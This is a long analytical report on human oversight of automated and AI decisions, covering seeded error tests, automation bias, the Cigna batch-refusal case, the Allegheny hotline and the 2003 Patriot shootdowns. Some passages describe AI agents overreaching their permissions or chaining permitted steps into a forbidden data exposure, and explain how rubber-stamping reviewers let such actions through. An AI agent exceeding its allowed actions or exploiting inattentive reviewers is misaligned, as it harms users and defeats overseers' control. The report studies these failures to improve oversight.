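Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgment. Settling the question requires an estimate of how often VioGén is wrong. Officers departed from its recommendations in only 5% of cases, so they could have corrected at most a quarter of its errors if it were wrong 20% of the time, but all of them if it were wrong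 1% of the time.

A detection rate without a false-alarm rate can mislead just as badly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that review recommendations, uses signal detection theory's distinction between sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will raise both the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f without improving her sensitivity.

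### Planting bad proposals

The most direct way to estimate d is a seeded test, which adds known bad proposals to a reviewer's normal work and counts how many she catches. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. For banks that use AI agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes inserting proposals that contain a material error and blocking them before they take effect.

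The detection rate depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect which the compulsory checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A company that wanted a flattering detection rate could plant errors that are easy to catch.

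Another test of people supervising agents found a far higher detection rate than Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who answered permission prompts as they came up approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions and stopped the other 60% or so, while the actions the task required mostly still went ahead. Neither figure is the detection rate of human reviewers in general.

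Planting bad proposals may also change how alert the reviewer is. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a failure that the checks had exposed, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is suggestive at most. If the effect is real, frequent planting measures a reviewer who is more alert than usual. However, planting only a few bad proposals gives an imprecise estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, for example, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

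Experiments with real overseers need specialist skills, may not carry over to other settings, and may need repeating when the system or the staff change. Some harms also have no agreed definition. Fairness, for example, has several standards that no system can satisfy all at once, so a tester who wants to plant an "unfair" proposal has to choose one first. A regulator could avoid these difficulties by using a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had training. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, accept that checklists are cheap but warn that they may certify oversight that doesn't work.

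Seeded tests can also damage the work they measure. If managers punish people for missing planted errors, a sensible reviewer will start rejecting anything doubtful, which raises f as well as d. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. They also say it is an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

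### Evidence from ordinary records

Most organisations will rely on evidence that is easier to collect from their logs, such as time per decision, which has some value. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the difference is presumably time spent repairing the defect. A very short time is better evidence of a failed review than a long time is of a good one. If an office sets a minimum time, some reviewers will leave the file open while they do something else.

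Visible activity is a poor indicator of whether a reviewer will catch a defect. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading. Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much either. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, participants rated their confidence that the solution was right at four or five out of five.

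As the three reviewers illustrate, a rejection rate doesn't show how carefully someone reviews. In its guidance, the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) financial centre tells firms to track how often and why reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and to flag those who routinely agree with it. A flag set at 95% agreement would pick out the careful reviewer along with the other two. Rejections don't prove that a check works well, either. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a refusal by an automated check, and presents this as evidence that the check is "doing real work", but random refusals could have produced the same figure. If managers demand a minimum rejection rate, reviewers can meet it by returning files over trivial faults, and they can raise an edit rate by changing a few words.

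Checking whether the rejections were right is more useful. Each reviewer in the table rejected about 311 proposals. The careful reviewer's rejections included 90 harmful proposals, the inattentive reviewer's 14, and the random reviewer's three. A second person could go through the rejections in a few days. That is a good reason to log every override with an explanation, as *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, advises. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which a tester gives deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, to check whether she maintains her disagreement under some pressure.

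Rejections don't show how much harm got through, so somebody also has to re-review a sample of approvals. This is laborious when harms are rare, because the sample must be large. Fewer than one in a hundred of the inattentive reviewer's approvals is harmful, and a random sample of 200 would contain no harmful ones about one time in six. The EDPS notes that sampling usually finds errors only after they have taken effect, and that it can miss a fault that affects a small group of people. It suggests sampling risky or low-confidence cases more heavily, which is sensible, but the raw error rate in the sample then no longer estimates the overall rate.

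The second reader should also work without seeing the first one's answer. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which one person confirms or challenges another's decision, from a parallel one, in which both judge independently, so the first judgment can't sway the second. Even independent readers will share a mistake if they work from the same flawed material. A second captain looking at the same coarse pictures would also have mistaken the drainage pipes for launchers.

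An average across all decisions can hide the fact that a checkpoint catches only one kind of error. The ICO gives the example of a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the score, profile and answers of a successful candidate but rejects another with a click because the program scored her low. This manager's review might catch most bad appointments but no bad rejections, so an auditor should measure the two separately.

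### Rating an agent by what its reviewers do

Hsu and colleagues build this kind of evidence into a formal rating. Their working draft, from a group at the non-profit MLCommons, proposes a "profile" for each AI agent that a financial firm deploys. The profile records how autonomously the agent works, where it works, what actions it may take and what controls apply, in a form that a test could prove wrong.

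Autonomy runs from T0, a tool that only reads or suggests, to T4, an agent that acts within fixed limits without real-time approval. At T2, a person approves every material action. For example, a loan agent gathers the applicant's records but pauses for approval before it writes anything to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A surveillance agent at this level closes low-scoring alerts itself and escalates any that involve a restricted security.

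A bank can't claim T2 just because its software requires approvals. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues rate the agent T3. In this report's terms, the rating follows effective rather than nominal autonomy. The evidence they ask for includes how long reviews take, edit and rejection rates, whether the screen shows what an action will affect, re-reviewed samples and planted errors. Because banks have an incentive to choose a favourable rating, their draft treats a claim without evidence as "unprofiled", which calls for repairs, suspension or a documented decision to accept the risk.

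The proposal is sound in principle, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the thresholds that would separate a T2 log from a T3 one. Timings and rejection counts alone may not be enough to distinguish them, so the distinction will have to rest mainly on the planted errors and re-reviews. T3 may also be too favorable a rating for some of these agents. An agent built for T3 asks for help selectively, so a request alerts the person to something unusual, but an agent that asks about everything gives no such warning once its reviewer has stopped reading.

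### Finding the point of failure

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that can help explain a low detection rate. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that a workable action exists in the circumstances.

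In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. Yet in 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect. In five, the participant had the evidence but misread it, and in four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Showing these participants what to test would probably have helped more than telling them to be more careful.

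### Harm that the detection rate leaves out

The formula p(1 − d) treats p as fixed, but a checkpoint can change what the system proposes. Anthropic reports that when its automated check blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Engineers who know that somebody reads the proposals may also work more carefully on the program. A checkpoint that rarely rejects anything could therefore still prevent harm.

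A checkpoint can also have the opposite effect, increasing the share of proposals that are harmful. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect reviewers to catch the errors. If that doubled the harmful share from 1% to 2%, a reviewer would have to catch half of the harmful proposals to keep harm at its original level. With the inattentive reviewer, 172 harmful actions in 10,000 would get through, compared with 100 if the organisation had tested the program properly and employed no reviewer. A seeded test can't detect either effect, because the tester chooses the bad proposals. Detecting them requires comparing what the system does with and without the checkpoint.

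Some harms can't be seen in any single proposal. An agent might copy customer records into a shared folder and later open the folder to an outside contractor, and each step could look acceptable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. Similarly, discrimination can take the form of a slightly lower success rate for one group, which shows up only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues assign such patterns to a separate "systemic" layer of oversight, in which people such as developers study aggregate results and can retrain or redesign the system.

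Harms also differ in severity, but d counts them equally. Suppose 95 of the 100 harmful proposals would each do one unit of damage and the other five would each do a hundred. A reviewer who stops all the small ones and none of the large ones has a detection rate of 95% but lets through 500 units of damage. A reviewer who stops only the five large ones has a detection rate of 5% but lets through 95 units. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In the formula, this means calculating p(1 − d) for each kind of harm, multiplying it by that harm's severity, and adding the results.

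The weights are hard to determine. Anthropic grades harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where a fully reversible change to local files scores 0, damage such as deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo, and note that on this measure an agent that reads data unsupervised is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Both scales rank harms, but neither establishes how many overwritten files are as bad as one lost database. An organisation can avoid weighting harms by reporting a separate detection rate for each grade.

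## Why do reviewers approve what they should stop?

People who know that a machine can be wrong still approve many of its mistakes. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Half received the model's own suggestions, and for the other half the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with the unaltered suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed ones. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the gap on the other three was about 29 points. About 70%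 of participants chose to use the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group working without the model, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Another experiment suggests that bad advice itself does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI recommendations helped them a great deal, but incorrect ones lowered their accuracy to well below baseline.

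### The machine's answer and its silence

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, as the physicians did, which is called an error of commission. It can also lead her to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, which is called an error of omission. The benefits clerk would make an error of omission if she overlooked a misread payslip because the program hadn't marked the claim as doubtful.

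*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who flew without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) adds that the participants were 80 student volunteers, and that those with the aid had far lower response rates than those who had only their instruments. The aid was meant to be an extra safeguard, but the students seem to have relied on it instead of checking their instruments.

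In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Busy reviewers sensibly shift their attention away from a system that nearly always works, but they can then miss the rare errors the organisation employed them to catch.

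Some people know they are approving work without checking it. Before their test of coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One had examined the system's work at first but stopped once it was clearly doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third was well aware of not checking and called it a problem of discipline. Others noticed their lack of checking only afterwards, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

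A reviewer's account of how she checked is also unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation failed or misled them. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that never appeared.

It is less clear that an AI's early success makes reviewers complacent. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. Ten figures may be too few for trust to build up, or participants may have judged each figure separately.

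### Rare errors

Reviewing a good system is also difficult because there is seldom anything to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in only 1% of them. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn.

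*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) points to a consistent finding that people demand more evidence as targets become rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets stays much the same. They then miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. This differs from the obvious explanation, which is that people become bored and stop seeing the targets. In a leading account, people also have a threshold for how long they search before giving up.

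Reviewers have some reason to be less suspicious when bad proposals are rare. Suppose a payslip from an unknown employer appears in 80% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones. If half of all proposals are bad, a proposal with such a payslip has a 94% chance of being bad. If only one in a hundred is bad, the chance falls to 14%. A clerk would be right to find the same payslip less alarming in the second case. Whether she should still return the proposal depends on how much damage approving a bad one does compared with an unnecessary return.

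Telling people after each item whether they were right can make them more likely to miss rare problems. In experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, Caruso and colleagues found that people showed this tendency only when they received such feedback. They attribute it to long runs of confirmed "nothing there" answers, which teach people how rare the target is. Reviewers in an office where almost every approved proposal turns out fine may learn the same lesson. This is an extrapolation, since most of the research concerns searching pictures, not judging claims or computer code. If it holds, reviewers will tend to be less suspicious of more accurate programs.

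The slow decline of attention over a shift is harder to detect in ordinary data. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 on each of the rest. The drop could reflect fading vigilance, but people also get quicker as they learn a task, and time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy.

### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first value one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly a suggestion can influence judgment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first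 ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and nearly a third of those after the first ten were wrong, so the figures don't predict what happens in a hospital. They also don't distinguish anchoring, where a radiologist starts from the suggested category and adjusts too little, from deference, where she forms her own view and then drops it.

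A more recent experiment isolates the second possibility. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw the AI's figure. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side 38 times, or about 7%, and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times. The 7% understates the problem, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Still, these experts mostly kept to their first estimates. Committing to an estimate beforehand may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

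Anchoring also makes people's mistakes more alike. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch. Anchoring can also change people's opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which writing with a chatbot's help shifted both the views in the text and the writers' own views towards those in the chatbot's output.

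### Nothing to check against

Some wrong approvals involve no bias. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error in their greenhouse-gas figures. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like mistyped numbers and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule for which figures count, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. For one company the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Recognising that it was right required knowing about two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity.

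So the same people let most of the rule-breaking errors through and rejected a correct figure. Lack of knowledge explains both results, though the first alone might suggest they were too trusting and the second alone that they were too suspicious. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly objected to the term "over-reliance" in the context of medical alerting systems. People miss unflagged problems for many different reasons, they argued, but the term suggests a fault in the user's attitude and can lead managers to a remedy that doesn't work.

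The captain with the coarse pictures of pipe lorries is in the same position, however little she trusts her program.

### When refusing costs more than approving

Returning a claim takes the clerk in the busy office far more effort than approving it. Beck and colleagues tested a much smaller difference in effort. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type corrected fewer wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

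The extra step in this experiment seems to have moved people's threshold for objecting without making them worse at the task, though the experiment is often cited, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, as an example of people taking mental shortcuts. The moved threshold can still do harm. If a missed error leaves a family without its rent and a needless return takes ten minutes, an office should not want a threshold that gives the two equal weight.

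A simple calculation shows how far incentives can move the threshold for returning a proposal. Let q be the probability that the proposal is bad, given what the reviewer has seen. Let L be what she loses by approving a bad proposal, and c what she loses by returning any proposal. Returning it is in her interest only if q is greater than c/L. For the odd payslip, where q is 14%, L has to be more than about seven times c. That may well be true for the office as a whole. For the clerk, c is a written reason and a mark against her daily target, and L may be close to zero if nobody ever traces a bad decision back to her. If c is larger than L, she has no reason to object except her conscience, even when she is certain the proposal is bad.

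Beck and colleagues found that offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small, and most people had no realistic chance of winning it. They may also have already been trying as hard as they could.

Evidence is mixed on whether accountability makes reviewers more careful. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that a manager can make reviewers feel accountable by asking for a signature.

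### Signing in batches at Cigna

A reported case from American health insurance combines missing information with lopsided incentives. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. The system checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for refusal and passes it to one of the company's doctors to approve the refusal, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

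Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to company documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000.

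Cigna had a financial reason not to allow five minutes for each review. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna had found it simpler to pay for cheap tests. Signing refusals in batches made them cheap too. In 2014, company officials considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that they would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than a proper review would cost. The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their cases. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few wrong refusals would come back to the doctor who had signed them.

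One refusal that did come back for review involved Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Automation bias does little to explain this. If the former employees are right, the doctors had no patient record in front of them to check the proposal against, so the process as designed caught none of the errors that only the file would reveal. A more sceptical doctor could have caught them only by opening files one at a time and falling behind on the scorecard.

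Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that its doctors refuse claims without examining them. It says the process speeds up payment for routine tests and denies nobody care, since it takes place after treatment. In a statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company added that the process "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". This matters little for human control, because a plain list can determine the outcome of claims as freely as a learned model if nobody checks the results. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, gave the better defence that it only identifies claims Cigna has a right to refuse. If so, most of the refusals may have been correct, but the list determined the outcome and the doctor's signature added only the appearance of a medical judgment.

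Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the system allowed Cigna to evade the individual review that the law requires. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that the court let the class action go ahead on 31 March 2025. The court has dismissed parts of the case, including, according to Cigna's formal answer (2025), all the plaintiffs' claims under one provision of the federal law on workplace benefits. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and they proposed that arguments over class certification run until March 2027. The court's schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. The plaintiffs have documents to support their allegation that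 the doctors' review was a formality, but no court has ruled on it yet.

### Reviewers who overrule the machine

The setup at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, looks likely to produce rubber-stamping. Hotline staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that used public records about the family to score each case from 1 to 20. For the riskiest cases, the screen showed an investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

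A technical fault then caused the program to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers did. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been marked mandatory about equally often, however low the displayed score was. Workers had more trouble correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

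Later outcomes also supported the workers' choices. When they investigated a case with an underestimated score between 11 and 15, the visit led to services for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for other cases in that range.

The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone could have opened an investigation without thinking about the score. The outcome for the child is the same either way, and good review may usually work like this. The reviewer reaches a judgment from her own evidence, and the machine's error doesn't change her decision.

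Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public responded to advice from an AI decision-support system. In both groups, fewer than 10% showed automation bias by following wrong advice, and rejecting correct advice was significantly more common. The study tested only errors of commission, so it doesn't show how often people miss something the system fails to flag.

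Distrust of AI output, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can look like vigilance. Beck and colleagues found that people with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. However, four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and suspicion improves accuracy when most of the output is bad. If only one figure in a hundred had been wrong, most of the figures these people rejected would have been correct.

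#### What separates the two patterns

The literature doesn't agree on how the kind of task affects whether reviewers over-rely on AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues associate automation bias with diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, and aversion with prediction, where everyone is sometimes wrong. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the studies it covered that detected automation bias had used predictions.

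Nine of the studies in the survey found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not had tested experts on a task from their own work. Five of the nine that did had used paid online participants with no stake in the answer, for example to guess whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly. That can't fully explain the bias, because Dratsch and colleagues also found it in radiologists reading mammograms, which is part of their job.

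Unlike the radiologists, the hotline workers had a good source of evidence independent of the machine's assessment. They heard the call, could open the records that the program had misread, and had learned to decide cases before it existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that all of this contributed, but they could not vary one factor at a time. They also ask whether workers who joined after the program arrived would do as well. That seems the most important open question about the case, since every office is eventually staffed by people who have never done the job without the machine.

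*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 clinical trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. The researchers could hardly tell them apart, which is good evidence that the assisted physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. The trial didn't test whether they would have stopped a dangerous suggestion, because nobody planted any.

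### Training, warnings and explanations

The evidence suggests that training in a profession protects people better than practice with a tool. In the mammography experiment, experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents in breast imaging on written cases and found much less automation bias at the higher level of training (odds ratio 0.09), though the size of that effect is very uncertain with so few residents. Because the Pakistani physicians had all just taken a 20-hour course about AI, the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough.

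Warnings can make people more suspicious, sometimes excessively. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-screening experiment in which participants became too ready to report cancers after researchers exaggerated how many they had missed. An employer could use this method to make overly lenient reviewers stricter, but it would mean misleading them. Real failures also make people more suspicious, although in Dissanayake and colleagues' test of coding agents the effect seemed to fade after a single correct task.

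Explanations can make over-reliance worse, though they are the remedy designers of AI systems most naturally try. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than working it out alone. If the benefits program highlights the line of the payslip that it read, the clerk can compare the two numbers in a few seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the claim looks doubtful adds to her reading without showing her any numbers to compare.

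The hotline program gave workers a number without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have helped workers spot the fault much earlier, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the original records, which held the correct information.

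## What happens when decisions come faster than people can judge them?

The clerk in the busy benefits office has thirty seconds for each claim because she receives 900 claims in a working day of 27,000 seconds. In general, if R reviewers each have T seconds to deal with N decisions, they have RT/N seconds per decision. If a sound decision takes fifteen minutes, or 900 seconds, the office needs thirty clerks. With fewer, some claims will go through without proper judgment, however conscientious the staff are.

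The formula gives an average, which can hide a shortage of time. Claims can wait in a queue until a clerk is free, so uneven arrivals do little harm, but other decisions can't wait. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, described his crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Such a crew has plenty of time for each decision when averaged over a day, but may have far too little during that minute.

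An office with too many decisions can hire more people or send fewer cases for review, but neither helps when a single decision has too short a deadline. Suppose an officer has ten seconds to respond to a warning, but needs a minute to notice it, understand it, decide and press the right button. Adding five officers would not make the response fast enough. They could divide up the checks, but they would then need time to tell each other what they had found. An air-defence crew facing a missile has this problem. An army working through a long list of buildings to bomb, as in Gaza or Iran, mostly has too many decisions instead, since a building will usually still be there in an hour.

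### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (2017) is an insider's account by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the US Army.

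The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. At first, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles, a task too fast and complicated for a person to take part in each step.

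Iraq's Al Samoud missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, and the longer-range Al Hussein six to seven, according to slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004). The crew could use only part of that time, because the radar first had to detect the missile and the interceptor needed time to reach it.

The crews also had poor information for correcting the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the radio system aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not share their tracks reliably, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters. The board also judged that the displays and software suited the conditions poorly. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government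 Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill in following aircraft.

The Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules let the crew fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they added what was in effect an approval checkpoint. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready.

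The checkpoint failed because the officer in charge did not realise that he was giving an approval. Radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only meant to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor carried its own seeker, which found the F-18.

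An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The director looks much like the operators Elish calls moral crumple zones, although his order did set off the launch.

The system's mistakes were very rare relative to the number of flights, but they made up a large share of its engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootings amount to about one per 20,000. Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted all nine missile engagements as successes or probable successes and called the missile defence a substantial success. A crew could therefore have excellent reasons to trust the system in general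 and still be wrong to trust a particular alarm.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, but Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He also argues that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He writes that the military's requirement for "positive human control" had little effect because officials considered it met if a "warm body" was at the control station. The two views are compatible if involvement means more than being present. Hawley wants crews who know the system can err and have practised on hard cases, though he says similar incidents still occurred in tests after the Army changed its training.

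*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on what happened before the crews arrived. It argues that flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software contribute to military accidents, with the Patriot shootings as one of four supporting cases. Hawley also criticises doing most testing after it is too late to change the design. On either account, telling the crew to be more careful during the minute of panic would have been a weak remedy.

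### Approval and veto under a deadline

The difference between the Patriot's two modes matters most when the operator runs out of time. Let a be the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer judges before the deadline, and s the share of those that she stops. If she has a veto, her detection rate d is a × s, because every proposal she fails to judge goes ahead. If the system needs her approval and she leaves unjudged proposals unanswered, d is 1 − a(1 − s), because only the harmful proposals she misjudges go ahead. With a at 30% and s at 90%, the veto stops 27% of harmful proposals and the approval requirement stops 97%.

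The approval requirement achieves this, but it also blocks the 70% or so of good proposals that she had no time to read. Organisations rarely tolerate that for long. If she clears the backlog by approving everything she has not read, d falls back to 27%, and compulsory approval protects people no better than the veto did.

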